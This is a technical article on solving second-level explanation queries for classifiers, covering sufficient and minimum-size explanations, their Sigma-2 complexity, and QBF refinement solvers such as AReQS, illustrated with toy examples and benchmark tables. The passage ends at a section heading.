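# Solving second-level explanation queries: counterexample-guided refinement, QBF solvers and implicit hitting sets

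## What a second-level explanation query asks, and the solvers involved

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a finite set of classes. A bank's model, for example, might take an applicant's income, age and debts and return "grant" or "refuse". Logic-based explainability uses proof to study single decisions of such models. Researchers write the trained model as logical constraints and run an automated solver on them to establish which input values were enough to force the outcome. Marques-Silva points out in *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026) that better-known methods such as SHAP, which scores features by importance, offer no such guarantee.

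Some questions about a decision need only a handful of solver calls. Second-level explanation queries, such as "What is the smallest set of features that forces this outcome?", are harder because they combine a search over sets of features with a claim about all inputs. This combination puts them one level above the problems that a single call to a standard solver can decide.

### Sufficient sets and how to shrink them

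Number the features 1 to m and write an input as x = (x1, ..., xm). Let κ(x) stand for the class of x. An *instance* is one particular input v together with the class c = κ(v) that the classifier gives it. A set X of features is *sufficient* for the instance when

> for all inputs x: if x_i = v_i for every i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A set of features X is sufficient if the class stays c whenever the features in X keep their values in v, whatever values the other features take. Most papers call such a set a "weak abductive explanation". An input that agrees with v on X but gets a different class is a *counterexample*, and one counterexample is enough to show that X is not sufficient. The formula ranges over every combination of values, including some that no real applicant could have. Marques-Silva (2024) mentions this as a possible criticism in the survey *Logic-Based Explainability* and cites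 work that adds constraints to exclude unrealistic inputs.

A toy classifier will serve here and in later sections. It has six features, each 0 or 1, and it outputs class 1 exactly when

> (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4 and x5).

Feature 6 does not affect the class. The instance is v = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), with class 1. Fixing features 1 and 2 at 1 guarantees class 1, so {1,2} is sufficient, and so is {3,4,5}. The set {1,3,4} is not sufficient, because the input (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1) agrees with v on all three features but gets class 0.

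A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added to it. If X is sufficient and X' contains X, then every input that agrees with v on X' also agrees with v on X, and therefore gets class c. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) states the general property, called monotonicity, that any superset of a weak abductive explanation is also a weak abductive explanation. In the toy example, the sufficient sets are exactly those containing {1,2} or {3,4,5}, which makes 22 of the 64 possible sets. Monotonicity also implies that a counterexample to a set is a counterexample to all its subsets. For example, the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) agrees with v on features 1, 4, 5 and 6, so it rules out all sixteen sets drawn from those four features.

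The full set of features is always sufficient but explains nothing, so people want a set with no unnecessary features. A *subset-minimal explanation* (called an "abductive explanation", or AXp, in the literature) is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. The toy instance has two, {1,2} and {3,4,5}.

Finding one of them is simple with an *oracle*, a solver that an algorithm calls repeatedly as a subroutine. The algorithm starts with all features and uses the oracle to check, for each feature in turn, whether a counterexample exists once that feature is free to vary. If none exists, the algorithm drops the feature permanently; otherwise it keeps it. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applied this procedure to neural networks, but the idea is much older. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive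 Explanations* (2022) traces it back at least to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and notes that some authors find it implicit in nineteenth-century work. On the toy instance, taking the features in order from 1 to 6, the procedure runs as follows.

| Feature tried | Set without it | Counterexample found | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2,3,4,5,6} | none | {2,3,4,5,6} |
| 2 | {3,4,5,6} | none | {3,4,5,6} |
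| 3 | {4,5,6} | (0,0,0,1,1,1) | {3,4,5,6} |
| 4 | {3,5,6} | (0,0,1,0,1,1) | {3,4,5,6} |
| 5 | {3,4,6} | (0,0,1,1,0,1) | {3,4,5,6} |
| 6 | {3,4,5} | none | {3,4,5} |

With six features, the algorithm makes six calls. One pass is enough because of monotonicity. When the algorithm keeps feature 3, it has found a counterexample to the current set without feature 3. The set only shrinks from then on, so the same counterexample still rules out dropping feature 3 at the end. Monotonicity fails for explanations that guarantee the class only with high probability, so a single pass no longer guarantees a subset-minimal result for them.

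How long each call takes depends on the model. Marques-Silva's survey lists decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotone classifiers among the families for which the whole computation takes polynomial time. For random forests and other tree ensembles, the computation is computationally hard and requires a solver.

### Where the second quantifier enters

The run in the table ended at {3,4,5}, although {1,2} would have been enough. The algorithm made no error, since dropping feature 1 was safe at the time, but doing so ruled out the smaller explanation. In this example, the size of the result depends only on which of features 1 to 5 the algorithm considers first. It ends with three features if that is 1 or 2, and with two otherwise. A random order therefore gives the larger set two times in five.

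The gap can be much larger than one feature. *ExplAIner* (2026) constructs decision trees with n + p features and an instance that has exactly two subset-minimal explanations: the first n features and the last p features. With n = 2 and p = 1,000, an unlucky order returns the explanation with 1,000 features instead of the one with 2.

Marques-Silva's survey acknowledges that subset-minimal explanations can in some domains be much larger than a human decision-maker can take in. This is why researchers are interested in a *minimum-size explanation*, a sufficient set with the fewest possible features. Finding one is difficult because, as *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) explains, it requires a search among all the subset-minimal explanations, and there may be a great many.

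Complexity theory works with yes/no questions, so Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, pose the problem with a bound k:

> Is there a set X of at most k features such that, for all inputs x, if x_i = v_i for every i in X, then κ(x) = c?

An algorithm that can answer this for any k can also find the minimum by binary search. For the toy instance, the answer is no for k = 1 and yes for k ≥ 2.

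Checking one given set takes a single quantifier, "for all inputs". The version with a size bound puts "there is a set" in front of it, and the order matters because the same set has to work for every input. Deletion search avoids the outer quantifier because removing features in any order leads to some subset-minimal explanation. The minimum-size query depends on choosing the right features, and monotonicity gives little help with that choice. With 100 features and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion candidate sets, each with its own condition over all inputs.

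The class NP contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly (in time polynomial in the size of the problem). "Is there a counterexample to X?" belongs to NP whenever the model is quick to evaluate, because the counterexample is the certificate and one run of the classifier confirms it. For the minimum-size query, the set X is an obvious candidate for a certificate, but checking it is the difficult part. Confirming by brute force that {1,2} is sufficient in the toy example means going through the 16 inputs that fix features 1 and 2, and with 100 features instead of six there would be 2^98 inputs to go through.

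The class for this situation is Sigma-2 (written Σ₂ᵖ in the literature), which contains the problems of the form "there is a Y such that for all Z, a quickly checkable condition holds". Barceló and colleagues use an equivalent definition, the problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it also had an oracle that answers NP problems in one step. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) shows how the minimum-size query fits this definition: guess a set of at most k features, then use the oracle to confirm that no counterexample exists. Where the check is easy, as it is for decision trees, the oracle is unnecessary and the query is in NP. The next section covers the hardness proofs that show for which models the query needs the second level.

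Most researchers believe that Sigma-2 is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, there is no compact way to rewrite every Sigma-2 question as a single NP question. The obvious rewriting replaces "for all inputs" with one copy of the condition per input, which means 64 copies for the toy classifier and about 10^30 for a hundred binary features.

### Contrastive explanations

The opposite question is how the decision could have come out differently. A *contrastive explanation* (CXp) is a subset-minimal set Y of features whose change alone can alter the class: some input agrees with v everywhere outside Y and gets a class other than c. To bring the toy instance to class 0, one has to break both halves of the rule, so a contrastive explanation takes one feature from {1,2} and one from {3,4,5}. There are six of them:

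> {1,3}, {1,4}, {1,5}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {2,5}.

Here the smallest set is much easier to find. The query is whether there is a set Y of at most k features and an input that differs from v only on Y and gets another class. The two "there is" quantifiers are adjacent, so they merge into one. The input is enough to certify a yes answer, so the query stays in NP.

A *hitting set* of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the subset-minimal explanations of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The theorem adapts a result from the 1980s by Raymond Reiter on diagnosing faulty systems. An explanation must hit every contrastive explanation because, if a set X misses some contrastive explanation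 Y entirely, holding X fixed leaves all of Y free to change, and with it the class.

In the example, {1,2} contains a feature from each of the six pairs, and so does {3,4,5}. No single feature is in all six (feature 1 is not in {2,3}, for instance), so the minimum size is two. Feature 6 is in none of the pairs, so it is in neither subset-minimal explanation. Another query, *feature relevancy*, asks whether a feature occurs in at least one subset-minimal explanation, and for many models it lies above NP.

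A minimum-size explanation is therefore a smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations. However, the full list of contrastive explanations can be too long to compute. For example, a rule like the toy one, but with twenty groups of three features and "or" between the groups, has twenty subset-minimal explanations and 3 to the power 20 contrastive ones, about 3.5 billion. The implicit hitting set method, described in a later section, needs only part of the list.

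### The solvers

The Boolean satisfiability problem, SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a given formula true. Solvers take the formula as a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables or negated variables, all of which must be true together. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP can be translated into it. Since the 1990s the leading solvers have used conflict-driven clause learning. The solver sets variables one at a time, works out the consequences and, when it reaches a contradiction, adds a clause that forbids the combination of values responsible. In the main track of the 2026 SAT Competition, the winning program solved 276 problems within 5,000 seconds each, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026). The rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* also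 require entrants to supply a certificate for every answer, including "unsatisfiable". This matters for explanations because the claim that a set of features is sufficient is a claim of unsatisfiability, namely that no input agrees with v on those features but gets a different class. Models that compute with real numbers, especially neural networks, need related solvers that handle arithmetic, either SMT solvers (satisfiability modulo theories) or MILP solvers (mixed-integer linear programming).

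A classifier must be translated into clauses before a SAT solver can reason about it, and this step introduces new variables. For the toy rule, let a stand for "x1 and x2", let b stand for "x3 and x4 and x5", and let o stand for the class, "a or b". Three clauses define a: (not a or x1), (not a or x2) and (a or not x1 or not x2). Four define b in the same way and three define o, for a total of ten. Six clauses of the form (x1 or x3), one per contrastive explanation, would express the same rule without a, b and o. But for the rule with twenty groups, this direct version needs 3.5 billion clauses, while the version with auxiliary variables needs 101. Unlike features, the auxiliary variables cannot be chosen freely, because the input determines their values.

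In MaxSAT, some clauses are hard and must hold, while the others are soft and each carry a weight. The task is to satisfy all hard clauses while minimizing the total weight of the violated soft clauses. In an example from a tutorial at the planning conference ICAPS (2013), the hard clauses are (not x) and (z or w), and the soft ones are (x or y) with weight 4 and (not y) with weight 1. Since x has to be false, setting y to false violates the clause of weight 4 and setting it to true violates the clause of weight 1, so the optimum is 1. Both kinds of set from the toy example can be found with MaxSAT. For a smallest contrastive explanation, the hard clauses are those of the model together with "the class is not c", and each feature contributes a soft clause of weight 1, "x_i keeps its value v_i". The optimum is 2. For a smallest hitting set, each feature gets a *selector variable* s_i, which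 is true when the feature belongs to the candidate set. Every known contrastive explanation becomes a hard clause such as (s1 or s3), every feature contributes a soft clause (not s_i), and the solver returns {1,2}.

A quantified Boolean formula, QBF, binds its variables with "there is" and "for all", and can therefore express the minimum-size query directly. Beyersdorff, Janota and colleagues (2021), in *Quantified Boolean Formulas*, describe the field as an offshoot of the practical success of SAT solving. How much the order of quantifiers matters is plain from a pair of examples by Heule, in *Reasoning with Quantified Boolean Formulas*. The clauses (x or not y) and (not x or y) together state that x equals y. "For all y there is an x" is then true, since x can copy y, while "there is an x such that for all y" is false. SAT is the special case with a single block of "there is" variables.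 With no limit on the number of blocks, the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, as *Structure-Aware Lower Bounds and Broadening the Horizon of Tractability for QBF* (2023) recalls. Explanation queries need only two blocks, a fragment with the name 2QBF, and formulas that begin with "there is" in this fragment are the standard complete problem for Sigma-2. With selector variables the minimum-size query becomes

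> there are s1, ..., sm, at most k of them true, such that for all x1, ..., xm: if x_i = v_i wherever s_i is true, then κ(x) = c.

κ(x) cannot be written as clauses without the auxiliary variables, which this formula does not yet quantify. Their values depend on x, so they must be quantified after it. *Complexity Issues in Finding Succinct Solutions of PSPACE-Complete Problems* explains that a circuit's internal variables are bound with an innermost "there is" because the circuit's output is whatever value is consistent with its gates. Writing a two-block query as clauses therefore adds a third quantifier block. Binding the auxiliary variables with "for all" avoids the third block, but the condition must then be stated as an implication, "if a, b and o have their correct values, then o is true", which is no longer a list of clauses.

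## 1995 to 2026: which explanation queries were shown to lie above NP

The guess-and-check argument shows that the minimum-size query is in Sigma-2 for every model that is quick to evaluate. This is only an upper bound, because Sigma-2 also contains easy problems. To show that a query needs the second level, one must prove that it is *hard* for Sigma-2, meaning that every Sigma-2 problem can be translated into a case of it in polynomial time. Such a translation is called a *reduction*. A problem that is both in a class and hard for it is *complete* for that class. The first hardness proofs came from logic and did not involve machine learning.

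### Abduction and short implicants

Abduction means reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it, as a mechanic does with a strange noise. The logic-based version starts with a knowledge base of formulas and a list of permitted hypotheses. An explanation is a set of these hypotheses that is consistent with the knowledge base and, together with it, entails the observation. *Complexity of Propositional Abduction for Restricted Sets of Boolean Functions* credits Eiter and Gottlob (1995) with showing that deciding whether an explanation exists is Sigma-2-complete. The "there is" quantifier ranges over sets of hypotheses, and the "for all" quantifier comes from entailment, since the observation must hold in every situation that the knowledge base and the chosen hypotheses allow.

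Explaining a prediction fits this scheme. The clauses that describe the classifier are the knowledge base, the statements "x_i = v_i" are the permitted hypotheses, and "the class is c" is the observation. In general abduction, it can be hard to tell whether any explanation exists, because a new hypothesis may contradict the knowledge base. This difficulty does not arise for predictions, because feature values taken from a real input never contradict each other, and all of them together always entail the class. The explanation query therefore has the same form as the problem in Eiter and Gottlob's theorem, but it is as hard only when it limits the number of features.

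The relevant work on that limit concerns implicants. An *implicant* of a formula is a partial assignment that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take, and a *prime implicant* is one that stops being an implicant if any variable's value is dropped. Barceló and colleagues point out that sufficient sets are implicants and subset-minimal explanations are prime implicants. The only difference is that an explanation must agree with the instance. If the toy instance were (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), the shortest implicant of the rule would still be "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1", but the instance has zeros there, so its minimum-size explanation would be {3,4,5}.

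Umans (2001) proved that *shortest implicant core*, a problem with the same kind of restriction, is Sigma-2-complete. The input is a number k and a formula that is an "or" of terms, each an "and" of literals (variables or negated variables), with one term chosen as the core. The question is whether some set of at most k literals from the core forces the whole formula to be true.

### From a formula to a neural network

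Barceló and colleagues reduce shortest implicant core to the minimum-size query for networks of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A small formula shows how the reduction works:

> (a and b and w) or (c and d and not w) or (a and b and c and d)

The last term is the core, and k is 3. The answer is no. For example, if a, b and c are held true, the formula is still false when d and w are both false. The other three choices fail in the same way.

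1. *Choose an instance.* The core dictates that a, b, c and d are true. It leaves w open, but an instance needs a value for every feature, and both values cause trouble. If w is true, {a,b,w} is a sufficient set of size 3. If w is false, {c,d,w} is. The explanation query would answer yes where the original answer is no.

2. *Copy the variables outside the core.* Replace w by k + 1 = 4 separate variables w1 to w4, write the formula out once for each of them, and join the four versions with "and". The versions share a, b, c and d. Now {a,b,w1} is no longer sufficient, because the second version can still fail when w2 and c are false.

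3. *Build the network.* For inputs of 0 and 1, a ReLU unit computes "not x" as max(0, 1 − x), and "and" over n inputs as max(0, x1 + ... + xn − (n − 1)). "Or" follows from these two. The resulting network has one input feature per variable and computes exactly the formula of step 2.

The reduction works because a set of at most k features cannot fix non-core variables in all k + 1 versions, so at least one version has all its non-core variables free. A sufficient set makes every version true, so its core features alone must make this one true. This version is the original formula with its variables renamed, so those core features answer the original question. Conversely, a short implicant from the core makes every version true. In the example, three features are no longer enough, and the smallest sufficient set is the core itself, which has four. The network stays polynomial in size because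 k is smaller than the number of literals in the core.

### How the answer depends on the model

For a linear model the same query is easy. Suppose a perceptron, a network without hidden layers, gives class 1 exactly when 5x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 − 4x4 is at least 6, and the instance is (1, 1, 1, 0). If every feature is free, the sum can fall to −4. Fixing feature 1 raises this worst case by 5, feature 4 by 4, feature 2 by 3 and feature 3 by 2. Fixing the features with the largest gains first raises the worst case to 1, then 5, then 8, which is above the threshold of 6, so {1,2,4} is a minimum-size explanation. The features contribute independently, so there is no need to search through combinations, and Barceló and colleagues prove that this greedy choice is always optimal.

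Decision trees fall in between. To check a candidate set, one removes the branches that contradict the fixed values and tests whether every leaf still reachable has class c. This takes linear time, so the query is in NP, but choosing the set is still hard. The hardness proof uses the problem of finding a dominating set in a directed graph without cycles, meaning at most k points such that every other point receives an arrow from one of them. Each point becomes a feature with value 1. The tree tests these features from the last point to the first, and at the first 0 it checks whether some point with an arrow to this one has value 1. The sets of features that guarantee class 1 are exactly the dominating sets.

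Putting trees into a forest brings back the hard check. Three trees are enough to reproduce the toy rule. One votes for class 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, another when x3, x4 and x5 are all 1, and a third always does. Two votes are a majority, so either half of the rule decides the outcome. With more terms, one adds more trees that always vote for class 1, and in this way a forest can express any "or" of terms. Asking whether the empty set is sufficient then amounts to asking whether such a formula is always true. This question is complete for coNP, the counterpart of NP in which every "no" has a short certificate. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that later papers extended the hardness results for minimum-size explanations to tree ensembles. (A later section covers explanations of random forests that avoid this hardness by giving up minimum size.)

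For nearest-neighbour classifiers with binary features, where distance is the number of features that differ, the minimum-size query is in NP when k, the number of training points that vote on an input, is 1. To look for a counterexample, one can take each training point of another class in turn and copy its values into all the free features. No other values bring the input closer to that point relative to any other training point, so if the point is still not the nearest, no setting of the free features will make it so. A candidate explanation can therefore be checked in polynomial time. This argument fails for k = 3, because the input may have to be close to two points at once, and copying one can move it away from the other. The general Sigma-2 upper bound still applies.

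| Model | Checking whether a set is sufficient | Minimum-size explanation with at most a given number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model (perceptron) | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbour, one vote, binary features | polynomial time | in NP |
| Nearest neighbours, three or more votes, binary features | in coNP | in Sigma-2 |
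| Random forest | coNP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |

Barceló and colleagues proved the entries for linear models, decision trees and ReLU networks. The entries for nearest neighbours are upper bounds that follow from the arguments above.

### What a completeness proof licenses

The query for networks belongs to Sigma-2, so a 2QBF solver can answer it. Because the query is also Sigma-2-hard, it has no compact translation into a single SAT call unless Sigma-2 equals NP.

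These hardness results do not predict how long a solver will run on a given model. The proof constructs networks from k + 1 near-identical copies of a formula, and a network trained on loan applications need not resemble them. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case among the limitations of their analysis. SAT is NP-complete, yet solvers can solve large industrial formulas. A query that is complete for the second level can also be solved without a QBF solver, by an algorithm that makes many SAT calls. How many calls it will need on models used in practice is an open question.

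### Small explanations and simple structure

Parameterized complexity can be used to predict running time more finely, by identifying which part of the input causes the blow-up. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where n is the input size and c is a constant. f may grow very fast, but when k is small the problem stays manageable even for large models. Trying every set of k features does not achieve this, because k appears in the exponent of n.

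In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) carried out this analysis for decision trees, decision sets (unordered if-then rules with a default class), decision lists (ordered rules) and ensembles of such models that decide by majority vote. The problem variants and parameter combinations gave 2,304 cases. They settled many of the tractable ones with a single theorem covering any explanation problem that a certain logic can express over a Boolean circuit. For ensembles, they had to add counting to that logic because a majority vote depends on how many models agree.

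Many of their hardness proofs start from the question of whether the model gives every input the same class or, in the terms used here, whether the empty set is sufficient.

Their results also show that a small explanation can still be hard to find. For decision sets and decision lists, finding a smallest contrastive explanation is W[2]-hard when the parameter is its size, which makes a fixed-parameter algorithm very unlikely. This follows by a reduction from hitting set, a standard W[2]-complete problem. The instance has every feature set to 0, and each set S in the collection becomes the rule "if every feature in S is 0, then class 0", with class 1 as the default. Changing the class to 1 requires breaking every rule, which means changing at least one feature from each set. A smallest contrastive explanation is therefore a smallest hitting set of the collection. The query is still in NP,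 so this hardness can't be inferred from its place in the polynomial hierarchy.

Deeper networks can also be harder to explain, although ordinary complexity classes do not capture the difference. The hardness results of Barceló and colleagues already hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. To separate shallow networks from deep ones, they studied the query that finds the smallest change that alters a prediction, with the number of changed features as the parameter. Under a standard type of assumption about parameterized classes, and with limits on the number of digits in the weights, this query is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for those with 36.

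### Circuits inside a network

The same quantifiers appear when researchers look for explanations inside a neural network. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's units that accounts for some behaviour. The simplest query asks whether some set of at most k units reproduces the network's output on a single input when all other units are switched off. This query is in NP because running the reduced network once is enough to check a proposed set. If the circuit has to match the full network on all inputs, the query becomes "there is a set of units such that for all inputs ...", and the upper bound rises to Sigma-2.

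Circuits also lack the monotonicity that makes subset-minimal explanations easy to find. If two units cancel each other out, switching off both leaves the output unchanged, but switching off only one alters it, so a search that removes units one at a time can get stuck at a circuit that is larger than necessary. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) is about such problems. Bassan and colleagues cite it for the observation that explanations typically become harder to compute as models grow more complex or less linear.

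### A query language that limits nesting

If each kind of explanation has its own quantifier pattern, a user could in principle write down the pattern and have a general evaluator answer the query. FOIL, an earlier language, allows this. Its variables range over partial inputs, and its formulas can express that the model accepts a complete input or that one partial input extends another. *ExplAIner* (July 2026) proves that no FOIL formula can define minimum-size explanations, even for decision trees, because the language cannot compare sizes. It also proves that nested quantifiers make some FOIL queries extremely hard.

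For decision trees, deciding whether "there is a Y such that for all Z, the tree outputs 1" is only NP-complete, because the innermost "for all" adds no complexity. Putting another "there is ... for all" pair in front makes the problem complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, and every further pair raises it by two more levels. For every level of the hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query is at least that hard on decision trees.

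The new language, also called ExplAIner, adds a comparison of sizes and two built-in tests, one for whether all completions of a partial input are positive and one for whether all are negative. It forbids alternation between unrestricted quantifiers, so a "for all" inside a "there is" may range only over single feature values, of which there are at most 2n for n binary features. On models where both tests take polynomial time, a fixed number of calls to an NP oracle decides any fixed query. Decision trees meet this condition, but ReLU networks do not (unless P equals NP), because their tests are the coNP-complete check from the table.

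The language can express feature relevancy within these limits. A feature is relevant if some sufficient set contains it and stops being sufficient without it. For a decision tree, the query needs only one existential quantifier and two quick tests. For more expressive models, it can be Sigma-2-complete, as a later section explains.

Finding an explanation can be harder than confirming one. The paper constructs an ExplAIner query whose answers, even on decision trees, no algorithm can compute with polynomially many NP-oracle calls unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. It then defines a smaller language, Opt-FOIL, for explanations that are minimal in some order, including minimum-size explanations of decision trees. The evaluation algorithm finds a first candidate and repeatedly queries the oracle for a better one until none exists, which takes at most polynomially many calls. The paper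 assumes a SAT solver as the oracle but reports no implementation or experiments.

### Probabilistic explanations

To get shorter explanations, researchers often ask only that the class stay the same with probability at least δ when the remaining features take random values. This replaces the "for all" condition with a count, so checking a set of features means measuring how many counterexamples there are instead of looking for one. Counting is widely believed to be harder than any problem in Sigma-2, and 2QBF solvers are not built for it. According to Bassan and colleagues, Wäldchen and colleagues (2021) proved the problem NP^PP-hard for classifiers written as lists of clauses, and the hardness extends to tree ensembles and neural networks. NP^PP is NP with an oracle for majority questions, such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

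Monotonicity can fail for probabilistic explanations even with two binary features. Suppose a classifier gives class 0 to (1, 0) and class 1 to everything else, the instance is (1, 1), and inputs are uniformly random. With nothing fixed, the class is 1 with probability 3/4. Fixing feature 1 lowers this to 1/2, so for δ = 0.7 the empty set meets the threshold but {1} does not. This failure of monotonicity is why even subset-minimal probabilistic explanations are NP-hard to compute for decision trees, although the strict version takes polynomial time.

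Bassan and colleagues found that monotonicity returns if one averages over all instances instead of explaining a single one. In the example, two random inputs have the same class with probability 5/8. If they also agree on feature 1, the probability rises to 3/4, and if they agree on both features, it is 1. In general, fixing another feature never lowers the average. They use this to compute subset-minimal global explanations in polynomial time for decision trees, and for any model when the distribution comes from a fixed dataset. In the fixed-dataset setting, they also approximate the smallest global explanation to within a constant factor, whereas they rule out any bounded approximation for single predictions. However, a global explanation only identifies the features that matter to the model on average, so an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a particular loan still faces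 the harder query.

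## 2011 to 2018: solving two-level formulas by refinement

A QBF solver's running time on a minimum-size query depends mostly on how it handles the "for all inputs" part. Before 2011, the two main methods were search and full expansion.

### Search and full expansion

A quantified formula can be read as a game between two players. The existential player sets the "there is" variables and tries to make the formula true, while the universal player sets the "for all" variables and tries to make it false. They move block by block, from the outermost quantifier inwards. The formula is true exactly when the existential player has a winning strategy.

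Search-based solvers assign the variables in this game one at a time. Bloem, Braud-Santoni and Hadzic (2016), in *QBF Solving by Counterexample-guided Expansion*, date the first complete solver of this type to 1998 and the QBF version of clause learning to 2002. In *On Conflicts and Strategies in QBF*, Bjørner, Janota and Klieber describe how the solver, after each decision, derives the values that now follow for either player. When one player has lost, the solver learns a clause that keeps this player from losing in the same way again. This resembles SAT solving, except that a search-based QBF solver has to finish an outer block before it starts on an inner one, while a SAT solver can branch on any variable.

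Expansion-based solvers remove the universal variables instead. "For all u, F" means the same as "F with u = 0, and F with u = 1", so they replace the quantifier with two copies of the formula. Once no universal variables are left, a SAT solver can solve the formula that remains. Each expanded variable doubles the formula, which causes the exponential growth described in the first section. QUBOS (2002), Quantor (2004) and Nenofex (2008) slow this growth, for example by narrowing the scope of each quantifier first, but they still put both values of every expanded variable into the formula.

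### The refinement loop

A few of the copies are often enough to settle the answer. In 2011, Janota and Marques-Silva's *Abstraction-Based Algorithm for 2QBF* presented an algorithm that adds a copy only when a counterexample shows it is needed. A later talk by Janota and Silva, *Machine Learning of strategies for efficiently solving QBF with abstraction refinement*, calls this "careful expansion". The algorithm follows counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a scheme from hardware and software verification. It solves a weakened version of the problem, tests the answer, strengthens the weakened version with any counterexample, and repeats.

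```
input: "there is X such that for all Y: F(X, Y)"

A := true
repeat:
    find values x for X that satisfy A              (SAT call)
    if there are none, return "false"
    find values y for Y that make F(x, y) false     (SAT call)
    if there are none, return "true" and x
    A := A and F(X, y)
```

A is the weakened problem, or *abstraction*. F(X, y) is a copy of the formula with the counterexample y plugged in, so only the outer variables X remain in it. Both searches are ordinary SAT problems. On the formula "there are a, b such that for all u: (a or u) and (b or not u)", a possible run is:

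| Round | Candidate | Counterexample | Added to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 0, b = 0 | u = 0 | a |
| 2 | a = 1, b = 0 | u = 1 | b |
| 3 | a = 1, b = 1 | none | |

In round 1, setting u = 0 leaves (a or 0) and (b or 1), which simplifies to a. In round 2, setting u = 1 leaves b. The only remaining candidate, a = b = 1, has no counterexample, so the formula is true. This formula does not need the loop, because its condition is a list of clauses. The clause (a or u) holds for both values of u only if a is true, so one can delete u. Deciding two-block formulas of this shape is in NP. The loop is useful for conditions that are not lists of clauses, such as the implication an explanation query produces.

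Because A contains only some of the copies in the full expansion, every solution satisfies A. The loop is therefore correct to report that no solution exists when nothing satisfies A. It is also correct to return a candidate that has no counterexample, since such a candidate is a solution by definition.

To see that the loop terminates, suppose it finds a counterexample y to a candidate x and adds F(X, y) to A. Every later candidate has to satisfy F(X, y), so y cannot be a counterexample to any of them, and x itself can't come back. Neither candidates nor counterexamples repeat. With p outer and q inner variables, the loop finds at most 2^p counterexamples and at most 2^q, whichever is smaller, and then needs one more round to finish. (Janota and Marques-Silva give the bound without this final round. The example has one inner variable and takes three rounds.)

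This bound is crude because a single counterexample eliminates every candidate it defeats. Some earlier loops for special kinds of two-level formula blocked only the candidate that had just failed, so they had to try candidates almost one by one. Janota and Marques-Silva expected their method to work well on problems where one counterexample defeats many candidates. Explanation queries are like this, because a counterexample to one set of features also defeats all its subsets.

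The drawback is memory use. A SAT solver can delete learned clauses to free space, because the formula already implies them, but deleting the copies in A could let a refuted candidate return. In the worst case, A grows to the full expansion.

### Explanation queries as input, and the first results

Janota and Marques-Silva's solver, AReQS, suits explanation queries in which "for all" binds the classifier's auxiliary variables, so that there is no third block. It takes input of the form

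> there is X such that for all Y: not G,

where G is a list of clauses. For an explanation query, G contains the clauses of the model, the clauses "if s_i is true, then x_i = v_i", and "the class is not c". Looking for a counterexample then means running a SAT solver on G with the selectors filled in, which is the same sufficiency check that the deletion algorithm makes.

The refinement needs more work, because A has to stay a list of clauses while "not G" is not one. AReQS first drops every clause of G that the counterexample already satisfies. It gives each remaining clause C a new variable z_C, adds clauses so that z_C can be true only if C is false, and requires at least one of these new variables to be true. (For explanation queries, all this comes down to one short clause over the selectors, as the next section explains.)

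The number of rounds can depend heavily on which candidates and counterexamples the SAT solver returns. A variant called AReQS-H steers the solver towards counterexamples that satisfy many clauses of G, since these leave a shorter and therefore stronger constraint. Finding the best counterexample would mean solving a MaxSAT problem in each round, which would take too long when there may be hundreds of thousands of rounds. AReQS-H therefore only changes the SAT solver's default choices to make good counterexamples more likely.

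Janota and Marques-Silva tested the solver on 1,602 formulas, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per formula. Its main rivals were struqs, which won the two-block track of the 2010 QBF evaluation, and QuBE7.1, a repaired version of a solver that would have won that track if the organisers had not disqualified it for inconsistent answers.

| Benchmark set | Formulas | struqs | QuBE7.1 | AReQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
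| 2010 evaluation | 114 | 30 | 93 | 101 |
| Circumscription (a form of default reasoning) | 117 | 6 | 113 | 117 |
| Short implicates | 140 | 30 | 23 | 62 |
| Robot planning | 999 | 516 | 921 | 974 |
| Mixed sample, no preprocessing | 232 | 15 | 47 | 51 |
| Total | 1,602 | 597 | 1,197 | 1,305 |

AReQS-H solved 1,310, only five more, although it cut the number of rounds by orders of magnitude on some formulas.

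The row on short implicates is the most relevant here because its problems are the dual of shortest implicant core, the problem used in the hardness proof for minimum-size explanations of neural networks. Given a formula, a clause and a number k, the task is to decide whether some part of the clause with fewer than k literals follows from the formula. AReQS solved almost three times as many of the formulas in this row as QuBE7.1, compared with 9 per cent more overall, although Janota and Marques-Silva describe its gains as evenly spread over the benchmark sets. It still solved only 44 per cent of them, by far its lowest rate on any preprocessed set.

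Preprocessing mattered a great deal. A preprocessor first simplified every QBF in the table except those in the mixed sample, and the count excludes formulas that it solved alone. AReQS solved 22 per cent of the unsimplified formulas.

### More than two blocks

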